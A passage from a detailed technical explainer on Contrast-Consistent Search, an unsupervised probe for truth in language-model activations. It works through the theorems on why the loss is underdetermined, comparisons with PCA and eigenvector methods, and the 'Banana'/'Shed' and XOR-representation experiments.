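|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 0, 1 | No | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are whales fish? | No | 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Does the earth orbit the sun? | Yes | 1, 0 | No | 0, 1 | 0 |

On the whale question, the character probe is wrong but perfectly consistent, since 1 and 0 add up to one, and perfectly confident, since one of the two numbers is 0. The other fourteen ways of answering the four questions are also perfectly consistent and confident. The loss scores each pair separately and averages the scores, so it never compares the answers to different questions. A probe gets a low loss if it firmly accepts either text in each pair and firmly rejects the other.

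Theorem 1 shows that reversing the answers to any selection of questions leaves the loss unchanged. The earlier ambiguity about which side is "true" is the special case where every answer is reversed. A few labels are enough to settle that case but not the general one. More unlabelled questions don't help either, because each new question doubles the number of answer sets with zero loss.

### Imperfect probes and the symmetric loss

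A real probe never quite reaches zero loss, because the sigmoid function only approaches 0 and 1. A second theorem shows that the loss formula still gives no reason to expect a slightly lower loss for the truth than for other sets of answers. The theorem first requires a correction to the formula.

The original confidence loss, as noted, favours low probabilities. The bias shows clearly in a probe that outputs the same number k for every text. Its loss is

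(2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1

This is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.20, compared with 0.25 at k = 0.5. A probe with no information does best by calling every text slightly more likely to be false than true. Farquhar and colleagues credit this observation to Fabien Roger. Their symmetric confidence loss is

min{p(x+), p(x-), 1 - p(x+), 1 - p(x-)}^2

This is small when either probability is close to 0 or to 1. The constant probe now does equally well at 0.4 and 0.6.

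Theorem 2 starts from any probe p, good or bad. Write f(q) for its "Yes" or "No" answer to each question and g(q) for any other set of answers. The theorem constructs a new probe:

p'(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

The operation ⊕ is defined by a ⊕ b = (1 - a)b + (1 - b)a. If a and b are each 0 or 1, this is the "exclusive or" of logic, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When a is a probability, the result is a if b = 0 and 1 - a if b = 1. The bracket is 1 on the questions where f and g disagree. So the new probe keeps both of the old probe's probabilities wherever the old probe gives the same answer as g, and subtracts each from 1 everywhere else. According to the theorem, the new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives the same answers as g.

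Take the earlier pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1. After the replacement they are 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 0.9. The sum now misses one from below instead of from above, and squaring removes the difference, so the consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The symmetric confidence loss takes the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and the replacement only rearranges these four numbers, so this part is also 0.01 both times. The "Yes" score, however, changes from 0.85 to 0.15. Under the original formula the total would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, which is why the theorem needs the symmetric version. (The proof overlooks questions with a score of exactly 0.5, which stay at 0.5 after the replacement. Nothing of substance depends on them.)

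For any set of answers, then, some function gives those answers and has the same loss as a truth probe. Training ten probes and keeping the one with the lowest loss therefore selects the probe with the most confident and consistent answers, whatever those answers are about.

### Which of these probes could CCS learn?

Both theorems allow a probe to assign any number to any text, but CCS trains a linear probe. Farquhar and colleagues say they prove only that the alternative probes exist. They do not prove that a linear probe can express them on real activations, or that training would find them.

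This gap matters because the original claim was about features in a language model, not every conceivable set of answers. There is no reason to expect a model to represent the results of coin tosses it has no information about, so Theorem 1 doesn't refute the claim that few other features in a model are consistent across negation. It shows that the loss itself excludes nothing, so any exclusion has to come from what the model represents and what the probe can read.

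Normalisation prevents a linear probe from confidently giving the same answer to every training question. Suppose it answered "Yes" to all of them. Its weighted sums would be positive for all the "Yes" texts and negative for all the "No" texts, so the average would be positive for the first group and negative for the second. But normalisation makes the average activation zero in both groups, so both averages must equal the probe's constant b, which can't be positive and negative at once. The same argument applies to answering "No" every time. In the example with four questions, this removes only two of the sixteen answer sets, and the character's is among those that remain.

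Whether a linear probe can express one of the remaining sets depends on what the activations contain. An activation that reflects only the character's opinion on whales is the same for both texts in the pair, so it cannot help the probe give them opposite verdicts. An activation that reflects only the final word differs between the texts, but normalisation removes that difference. The probe needs an activation, or a weighted sum of several, that reflects whether the final word is the answer this character would give, which depends on both the opinion and the word. Truth has the same structure, since "Are whales fish? Yes" is false because of the question and the final word together.

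Both of these combinations would obviously help a model predict dialogue. Why a model would represent a combination of two unrelated features is less obvious. The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses the possibility that models do so anyway ("XOR" means "exclusive or"). A commenter on the post distinguishes "basic" features from "derived" ones and expects the basic ones to be more prominent. In these terms, the intuition behind CCS is that truth is basic, even though contrast pairs define it as a combination.

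When many solutions fit equally well, which one training reaches depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible influences, but know of no robust argument that any of them leads to knowledge. In their experiments, linear probes learned irrelevant words or a character's opinion that the researchers had inserted into the text, so training can find at least some of the alternatives. They also cite Roger, who constructed several different probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy.

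### Widely believed statements

The coin-toss rule makes Theorem 1 general, but it is a poor example of what a probe might pick up in practice. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives more realistic examples, such as whether most people believe a sentence. Most people reject "The earth is flat" and accept "The earth is not flat", so a probe that tracked popular belief would give confident and opposite answers for the two sentences. It would agree with a truth probe where popular opinion is right and differ from it on common misconceptions, where a truth probe would be most useful.

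They also offer a general formula. For any sentence x and any property P that a sentence can have,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

The probability that x is true and has the property, plus the probability that x is false or lacks it, equals one. This is negation consistency for a compound claim. Levinstein and Herrmann apply it to "true and commonly believed" and conclude that this property passes the consistency check just as truth does.

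The formula doesn't quite match what CCS computes. Its second term is still about the belief in x, but a probe that applied the same test to both texts would check whether "not x" is true and commonly believed. If x is a fact that few people know, both texts fail that test, so the probe gives each a probability of 0 and the consistency loss is 1. "True and commonly believed" can reach zero loss only if the probe treats the second text differently, as the one in Theorem 1 does. "Believed by most people" is the stronger example because it can reach zero loss with the same test for both texts, provided most people have a view on the question.

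Levinstein and Herrmann expect that a stricter consistency check, using all the axioms of probability, would exclude some properties but not come close to isolating truth. It could exclude majority opinion, for example. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B", so the majority view is incoherent. Each person's opinions are still coherent, so a probe that tracked any one of them would pass.

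### CCS on plain sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. They used pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" instead of questions with two possible answers. The pairs were drawn from existing collections of statements about science and companies. Accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 57%. Normalising the activations made no real difference.

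The losses, by contrast, were very low. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter online version, reports losses between 0.002 and 0.004 for linear probes whose accuracy was 53% to 56%. A probe that assigned 0.95 to one sentence in every pair and 0.05 to the other would have a loss of 0.0025, so these probes were confidently giving the two sentences opposite labels that were almost unrelated to truth.

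They give more detail for a slightly more complex probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units:

| Layer of LLaMA 30b | CCS loss | Accuracy in % | Average output for plain sentences | Average output for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

In layers 56 and 60, the network had mostly learned to detect the word "not" or its equivalent. Normalisation was supposed to prevent this by giving the two groups the same average activation, but that argument holds only for linear probes. A network with a hidden layer can still use other differences between the groups, such as how widely their activations spread. In layer 52, the network reached a low loss in some other way, with no gain in accuracy.

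This is direct evidence that a probe on a real model can have both a low CCS loss and chance-level accuracy. It is weaker evidence that CCS ignores a truth direction when one is available. A linear probe on LLaMA 30b has several thousand weights, and the company collection included only 550 negated sentences. With more weights than training texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers, so it can easily reach a low loss on the training pairs.

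The probed layers may also have lacked a usable truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on the same three layers, and these reached 81% to 83% on scientific statements. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences from the other collections scored 37% to 41% on the negations of such statements, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative scientific statements and the negated company sentences to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%. If labels help so little, the late layers of this model may not represent the truth of negated sentences in a form that transfers. Levinstein and Herrmann don't report how accurate a supervised probe is on the contrast pairs themselves, which would have helped to settle this. One reader of the online version found that the best supervised probe on Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80, and recommends using middle layers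 instead.

A confident probe also does not mean that the model is confident. For a pair with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the original loss is 0.16, and moving them to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces it to 0.0001, even if the model is uncertain. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a CCS probe could at best recover which statements a model accepts, not how strongly it accepts them.

### A parallel in disentangled representations

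Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems to an older result about learning disentangled representations without labels. Such a representation uses a separate number for each independent factor in the data, such as the position or colour of an object in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation for arbitrary data if it sees only the data.

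The proof constructs two accounts of how the data arose. In one, the underlying factors are z, and in the other they are f(z), a transformation that mixes them. Both accounts produce the same distribution of data. For example, if two factors are independent and follow the standard bell curve, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve. The real pair therefore cannot be identified from the data, and a representation that separates one pair mixes up the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

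In both cases, the right solution and many wrong ones score equally well, and collecting more unlabelled examples doesn't separate them. But the older theorem applies to every method that uses only the data, while the theorems about CCS apply to a single loss function. Activations may well contain a sign that distinguishes what a model takes to be true from what it attributes to a character. The CCS loss doesn't use such a sign, but another unsupervised method might.

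Locatello and colleagues also caution that their theorem doesn't make the task impossible in practice. Real data has structure that the theorem doesn't account for, and according to the commentary, some models may naturally converge on the true factors. CCS could be defended in a similar way.

### When truth is the prominent feature

An underdetermined loss can still lead to the right answer if truth is easier to find than the other features that satisfy the loss. Burns and colleagues offered some support for this defence of CCS in their original paper. They found that CCS often needs little data to find truth, and that the PCA baseline often separates true from false as well. Both findings suggest that truth was a prominent feature of the texts they used.

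*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states the assumption behind CCS. The most prominent difference within a contrast pair is the final word, which normalisation removes. CCS then works if knowledge is the second most prominent difference, which is not guaranteed.

It is reasonable to hope that CCS finds the truth anyway, since much of machine learning depends on similar luck. A large network trained with labels can also fit its training examples in countless ways, most of them useless on new examples, yet it often generalises well. But a researcher with labels can set some aside to check this. CCS is meant for questions without reliable labels, where a probe that tracks a popular misconception would look the same as one that tracks the truth.

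As a fallback, Burns suggested in a separate 2022 essay that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and all of these beliefs could be consistent across negation.

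More recent evidence also suggests that a feature's prominence determines whether the probe finds it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using solutions to school mathematics problems with added features unrelated to correctness. Accuracy fell when the added feature was whether the solution agreed with the user, but barely changed when it was the tense of a sentence. Theorem 1 applies equally to both features, since a probe for either could reach zero loss.

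## Which part of the method produces its accuracy

CCS combines normalised contrast pairs with a loss based on negation consistency, which determines the probe's direction. If truth is already the most prominent difference within the pairs, the loss may add little accuracy. One way to test this is to keep the pairs but choose the direction with a simpler method.

### The same pairs without the consistency loss

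Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS and 70.1% for the PCA baseline. Another baseline, which looks for a direction along which the within-pair differences form two clusters, scored 70.2%. Scott Emmons drew attention to this comparison in May 2023. Farquhar and colleagues summarise his point as being that the PCA baseline is 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, so the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning seem to account for much of the accuracy. That ratio slightly overstates the baseline's effectiveness, because guessing scores 50%. The PCA baseline achieves about 95% of CCS's gain over guessing.

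The average gap between CCS and the PCA baseline is small, but some models show larger gaps, in both directions. CCS led by about three points on T5 and UnifiedQA but trailed by almost four on RoBERTa. On T0, which the average excludes, CCS led the PCA baseline by 12 points but was slightly behind the search for two clumps. CCS's accuracy also varied somewhat less across phrasings of a task.

Like the PCA baseline, the search for two clumps stayed accurate with the misleading prefix. On UnifiedQA, its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, within half a point of CCS.

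Farquhar and colleagues found much the same on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means generally matched or beat CCS across the layers they examined. They reported the results of every random start, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the one with the lowest loss out of ten, so the comparison puts CCS at some disadvantage.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers to individual questions. Two methods with accuracies a and b that make their mistakes independently would agree on a fraction ab + (1 - a)(1 - b) of the questions. For two methods that are each right 80% of the time, that is 68%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons, but any two reasonable methods would probably pass the test, since some questions are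 easier than others and both methods use the same activations. Comparing CCS with a supervised probe in the same way would show how much of the agreement is specific to CCS and PCA.

A better reason to expect agreement is that the two methods classify by the same rule. The two normalised texts have positions u = θ·φ(x+) and v = θ·φ(x-) along the probe's direction θ. CCS answers "Yes" when its score exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x+) > p(x-). Because the sigmoid function is increasing and the constant b is the same for both texts, this is equivalent to u > v. The PCA baseline also answers according to the sign of u - v, so the methods differ only in how they choose θ.

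Even there they have something in common. PCA chooses the direction along which the differences vary most, so it maximises the sum over all pairs of

(u - v)² = u² + v² - 2uv

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) credit Belrose and colleagues with this way of splitting up the PCA objective. The terms u² and v² are large when both texts lie far from the middle, much as the confidence loss requires. The term -2uv is large when the texts lie on opposite sides, which is a form of negation consistency. The subtraction therefore builds in the consistency structure that Farquhar and colleagues say PCA ignores entirely. The similar scores show that the particular CCS formula is unnecessary, but not whether some preference for opposite values is needed.

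### Random probes and repeated probes

Farquhar and colleagues took their random-weights baseline from Fabien Roger, who re-examined CCS in March 2023. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy. CCS did better, but it beat an untrained probe by much less than it beat guessing.

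Choosing the better of the two true/false assignments explains part of a random probe's above-chance accuracy, but with a few hundred test questions it adds only a couple of percentage points to a probe that has no information. The rest must come from the activations. Suppose truth accounts for half of the variance in the within-pair differences, and the other half is spread thinly over many unrelated directions. A random direction then picks up about as much truth as noise, and the average accuracy is exactly 75%. A random probe can only do this well if truth, or something that coincides with it, accounts for much of the variance.

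This would also explain why CCS needs so few examples. Burns and colleagues found that training on a single contrast pair sometimes worked well, though results varied widely between datasets. If truth dominates the differences, the difference within one pair points roughly in the right direction.

Roger then tested whether CCS finds the only direction that works. After training a probe, he trained another with a direction at right angles to the first, then another at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, removing the first probe's direction lowered CCS's accuracy from 92% to 91%.

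Accurate probes at right angles to each other could all detect the same signal, so finding 20 of them wouldn't show that the model has 20 separate notions of truth. For example, if each of 20 entries in the activations were a copy of one signal plus a little noise of its own, a probe that used only the first entry would be accurate, and so would one that used only the second. These probes would be at right angles to each other, but subtracting the average of the entries from each entry would remove the signal from all of them.

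Roger's other results fit this picture fairly well. When he removed the direction between the average true text and the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%. Different random starts of CCS also gave roughly similar directions, and a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate ones. But removing the difference between two averages also often disables linear classifiers on artificial data, including data built from two independent signals, so the drop in accuracy can't establish that truth has a single source in the model. "The truth direction" is best understood as one convenient choice among many directions that give nearly the same answers on these datasets but could give different answers elsewhere.

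### Probabilities that are not probabilities

CCS is motivated by treating the probe's outputs as probabilities that obey a law of logic, but on new questions they often don't obey it. Roger found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.20, the value for a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. His probes often called both texts in a pair true, or both false, which puts the "Yes" score near 0.5. The probes were still accurate because accuracy depends only on which output is larger. If a probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.7, the loss is very high, at 0.85, but the answer is still "Yes".

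Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the loss with one based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement from one text to the other. At one setting of an adjustable constant, the new loss gave probes with weights very similar to those of CCS. At another, it "tentatively" gave higher test accuracy, even though the probe outputs clustered around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues say this clustering casts doubt on reading the outputs as probabilities. Both sets of results suggest that CCS works through the geometry of the pairs, and that the probabilities are a by-product of how Burns and colleagues wrote the loss.

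### What each part of the loss does

Schouten and Bloem tested this more directly by training probes with only one of the two terms in the CCS loss. They used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, with 30 random starts for each dataset and the symmetric version of the confidence loss. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the five datasets where full CCS worked reliably.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
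|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency loss, which gives the method its name, matters less for accuracy than the confidence loss. The confidence loss is usually explained as a way to stop the probe from answering 0.5 every time, so Schouten and Bloem tried preventing this by other means. They fixed the length of θ so that it could not shrink to zero, and they removed every direction in which the training activations did not vary. Neither change helped much, alone or combined, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%.

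However, many directions remain along which the activations vary only slightly. All the texts lie close to the middle along these directions, so a probe that uses one gives both members of every pair a probability near 0.5. The two probabilities sum to nearly one, so the probe looks consistent even though it barely distinguishes the texts. Schouten and Bloem confirmed that probes trained on the consistency loss alone pointed almost entirely away from the directions of greatest variance, while probes trained on the confidence loss alone pointed strongly towards them. Full CCS lay in between.

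The confidence loss steers the probe toward directions along which the activations differ a lot. In contrast pairs, these directions often include the feature the pairs were designed to vary, especially when researchers read the activations at the answer itself. But the probe can also pick up a large feature unrelated to the contrast.

### Relative consistency as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem propose that a probe should look for *relative* contrast consistency, meaning that u + v should be small compared with u and v themselves. Three made-up directions illustrate the difference, each with the positions of the two texts in a typical pair.

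| Direction | u | v | (u + v)² | (u - v)² | 2uv | (u + v)²/(u² + v²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and nearly opposite | 3 | -2.8 | 0.04 | 33.64 | -16.8 | 0.002 |
| Almost no variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Very large, not opposite | 9 | 1 | 100 | 64 | 18 | 1.22 |

A method that minimises (u + v)², as the consistency loss roughly does, selects the direction with almost no variation. PCA maximises (u - v)² and selects the direction with very large variation. The direction that reverses within the pair scores best only in the last two columns, which measure relative consistency.

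The first of these measures compares variances by subtraction. Schouten and Bloem take the variance of the sums u + v and subtract the variance of the individual positions:

Σ(u + v)² - Σ(u² + v²) = 2Σuv

The squares cancel and only the products remain. Since u and v are both linear in θ, the result can be written as θᵀMθ, where M is a matrix computed once from the activations:

M = Σ[φ(x+)φ(x-)ᵀ + φ(x-)φ(x+)ᵀ]

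An eigenvector of M is a direction θ that M scales or reverses but doesn't turn, so Mθ = λθ, where the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. If θ has length one, θᵀMθ equals λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. Standard software finds it directly, without a random starting point or gradual training. The solution is unique up to its sign unless two eigenvalues tie. Because the sign is undetermined, it is ambiguous which side is "true", as it is in CCS.

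The other measure divides instead of subtracting, as in the last column. It ranges from 0 for texts that are exact opposites, through 1 for texts in unrelated positions, to 2 for texts in the same position, and it leads to a similar eigenvalue problem. Schouten and Bloem also tried starting from the differences u - v, hoping to separate the best direction for classifying texts from the best direction for altering the model's behaviour. This failed because the algebra gave the same directions in both cases.

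Where CCS was reliable, both versions matched it almost exactly. Elsewhere they mostly fell between its best and worst random starts. The comparison with PCA is more informative, because it depends on where Schouten and Bloem read the activations. At the answer itself, PCA did about as well as CCS on the five datasets above. At the full stop after the answer, the results were as follows (in percent):

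| Dataset | CCS, median | PCA baseline | Eigenvector, subtraction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and their countries | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 88 | 87 | 89 |

On three datasets PCA's first component scored close to chance, but a later component was accurate on each. The second scored 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scored 94% on comparisons. The first component captured some larger source of variation because PCA's objective includes u² and v² as well as the contrast. These results qualify Emmons's argument. PCA matches CCS when the contrast dominates the differences, as it did in the 2022 experiments, but a preference for opposite values matters when another source of variation is larger.

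### When the pairs contain more than one contrast

CCS returns one direction, while the eigenvalue problem returns a full set, ordered by how strongly each reverses within the pairs. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger in magnitude than the rest, which indicates that the pairs isolate a single feature. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues were closer together, and CCS scored from 49% to 90% at the answer token depending on its random start. CCS was generally unreliable on the datasets with no clear leading eigenvalue, so the random start may determine which of several real features CCS finds.

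COPA, one of the ten datasets from 2022, has such a rival feature. Each question describes an event and asks which of two statements is its more likely cause or effect. Two eigenvalues stood out. The leading eigenvector gave 53% accuracy, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, it separated the guests going hungry from the guests being gracious. The second eigenvector gave 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

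This distraction arose naturally from the data. One of the two choices is often gloomier, so the contrast pairs vary in mood as well as correctness. The interpretation of the first eigenvector is based on a small set of examples, and the researchers needed the correct answers to see that the second eigenvector was better. The eigenvalues alone would have shown that there were two candidates, but not which one represented truth.

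Schouten and Bloem also introduced a second contrast on purpose, by varying both the country in a statement about a city and the statement's polarity, meaning whether it contains a negation. This gives four versions of each statement:

| Statement | Underlying claim | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | correct | affirmative | true |
| Paris is in Japan | incorrect | affirmative | false |
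| Paris is not in France | correct | negated | false |
| Paris is not in Japan | incorrect | negated | true |

"Contrast-Consistent Search under Misleading Prompts" summed all four versions and looked for directions along which the sum varied unusually little. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the underlying claim was correct, regardless of negation, and the third by polarity. The three directions are at right angles and span a small subspace that contains both truth and polarity, which replicates a 2024 finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler.

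There are three directions partly because four points can differ from their average in at most three dimensions. The more interesting result is that the eigenvectors line up with these particular features and that truth comes first. If the pairs contain only affirmative statements, truth always matches the correctness of the underlying claim, so a probe can use any mixture of the two directions. On negated statements, the component for the underlying claim has the wrong sign. This could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes trained on affirmative sentences did worse than guessing on negated ones.

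### What "most prominent" means

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent. The algebra makes this more precise. The probe can find a feature if it has opposite values in the two texts of a pair and the text with the higher value varies from question to question. Normalisation removes the feature if the same text always has the higher value. Among the remaining features, the probe favours the largest. A feature with values a and -a in the two texts contributes -2a² per pair to the subtraction measure, so a feature twice as large counts four times as much. CCS only approximates this rule. It also somewhat favours directions of high variance, and PCA favours them more strongly.

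On film and product reviews, the largest feature of this kind is whether the label fits the text, so almost any method succeeds. On COPA, that feature is second to mood. When researchers insert a character's opinion into the text, agreement with that opinion may also be a larger feature than truth.

The rule also predicts a failure that involves no rival feature in the text. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that Burns and colleagues trained only on balanced questions, and reports that an imbalance can prevent CCS and similar methods from working. Suppose a truth feature is 1 for true texts and -1 for false ones, and "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions. The average over the "Yes" texts is then 0.8, and normalisation subtracts it, which leaves 0.2 for the true "Yes" texts. The "No" texts shift the other way, so 90% of pairs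 end up at 0.2 and -0.2 instead of 1 and -1. The variance of the within-pair differences along this feature falls from 4 to 1.44. The model's representation of truth has not changed, but the rule would now favour a competing feature with a variance of 2. Anyone using CCS on questions with unknown answers has no direct way to check for this, because balancing the questions requires knowing the answers.

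## Experiments in which the probe reports a character's opinion

On COPA, the mood of the answers happened to be a feature that a probe could find instead of truth. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added such competing features to the text so that they could check whether a probe had found one. In their best-known experiment, a character called Alice comments on a film review, and probes trained without labels predict her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

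Farquhar and colleagues used three models. T5-11B is one of the six models tested in 2022, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it that was fine-tuned to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B is much larger and has no separate encoder. The questions came from three of the 2022 datasets: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (the topics of short texts). They left out the other seven datasets for legal reasons or because the 2022 results on them were poor.

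Each experiment compares an ordinary prompt with a modified one, with new probes trained on each. The probes use the last token's activations, taken from the encoder's output in the T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues ran every method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different sets of starting weights. They reported every run rather than only the one with the lowest loss, so any disagreement between runs is visible. Because the 50 CCS probes are trained on the same activations, they show only how much the starting weights matter. Evidence that a result is general has to come from the different models and datasets.

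### "Banana" and "Shed"

The simplest modification added a meaningless word to the end of each text. For a random half of the IMDb questions, both texts in the contrast pair ended in "Banana", and for the other half both ended in "Shed". One pair might end in "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana". Since the word has nothing to do with the review, a probe that tracked it perfectly would be right about the review half the time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored each probe twice, once against the review's sentiment and once against the added word.

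With the ordinary prompt, the unsupervised methods predicted review sentiment well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means predicted the added word instead. A substantial number of the CCS probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy, and the others predicted neither the word nor the sentiment.

Choosing the run with the lowest loss would have hidden this split without solving the problem, because by Theorem 1 a probe for the word can reach zero loss, as can a probe for the sentiment. A split between seeds also does not reliably indicate that someone has tampered with the text. Schouten and Bloem found that the results of CCS depend on its starting weights for some unmodified datasets too.

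The activations still encoded sentiment. A plot of their three main directions of variation shows two large groups, one for each word, and a fainter separation by sentiment. Logistic regression with labels also did well throughout these experiments, but this is weaker evidence because Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on its own training questions, which it may have partly memorised.

On DBpedia, however, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, ahead of the added word. PCA and k-means stayed accurate there, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word.

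Ordinary datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their texts. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in an online post about the paper that real data can contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why".

### How a linear probe can find the word

Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent truth, questioned the result in the comments on this post. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both of them the same probability. That violates negation consistency as badly as possible, so CCS should have avoided such a probe.

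Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had learned a combination of the added word and the label. In the notation of the theorems, it computes "ends in Banana" ⊕ "has the label negative". The table compares this probe's outputs with those of a plain word detector.

| End of the text | Word detector | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
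| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combined detector gives opposite outputs within each pair, so its loss is zero. It outputs "positive" for every Banana question and "negative" for every Shed question, so it sorts the questions by word. The plain detector has a consistency loss of 1 on every pair and a "Yes" score of 0.5 on every question, so it could not have produced the reported accuracy.

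This explanation requires the probe to detect an exclusive or, which a linear probe cannot compute from its two ingredients. Suppose one activation is 1 for Banana and -1 for Shed, another is 1 for "positive" and -1 for "negative", and the probe multiplies them by weights w and v and adds a constant c. The two texts it should accept get the sums w + v + c and -w - v + c. Both must be positive, so their average, c, must be positive. The two it should reject get w - v + c and -w + v + c. Both must be negative, so their average, which is also c, must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so the model must already have computed the exclusive or and stored it along a separate direction.

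Shah claimed that models do this. Normalisation removes the direction for the label but not the direction for the combination. He also pointed out that more normalisation wouldn't help, because removing all combinations with the label would also remove the truth.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks reports that Shah was right, although he had set out to disprove the claim because he thought it couldn't be right in general. He took statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained supervised probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, "Alice" at the start or the word "not". The task gives the model no obvious reason to track this combination. When Marks subtracted separate averages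 for the statements with and without "not", much as CCS does for its two groups, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the combination. He got similar results with texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

He also scrambled the model's weights as a control. The names and the word "not" were still readable from the scrambled model, but the combination wasn't, so it must come from something the model learned in training.

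One reader noticed that some probes on the scrambled model scored below 50%, which should not happen on independent data. Marks traced this to his small dataset. If statements about India are mostly true in the training part of a balanced dataset, they are mostly false in the test part, so a probe that memorises such chance patterns does worse than guessing. This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain the nearly perfect ones, and Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts as a check. Another reader tried to detect the exclusive or of a name and the sentiment of an Amazon review in a different model, and reached at most 75%. A probe without access to the exclusive or could do as well, because "the name is Alice or the review is positive" agrees with it in three of the four cases, and a linear probe can always compute "or" from the name and the sentiment.

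So models often store such combinations, but perhaps not always, and the reason is unsettled. Shah suggested that storing the combination lets later layers compute any logical function of the two features. Another commenter suggested that models compute many combinations early on because the ones needed later can't yet be determined. A third proposed that the combination is a by-product of one feature's presence slightly changing how the model computes another.

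The last idea would be enough to explain the Banana result. Let d_B be the difference between the activations of the "positive" text and the "negative" text when both end in "Banana", and d_S the same difference when both end in "Shed". Suppose for simplicity that these are the same for every question with that word. Subtracting the averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts then takes the mean of d_B and d_S away from each difference, which leaves

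Banana questions: d_B - ½(d_B + d_S) = ½(d_B - d_S)

Shed questions: d_S - ½(d_B + d_S) = -½(d_B - d_S)

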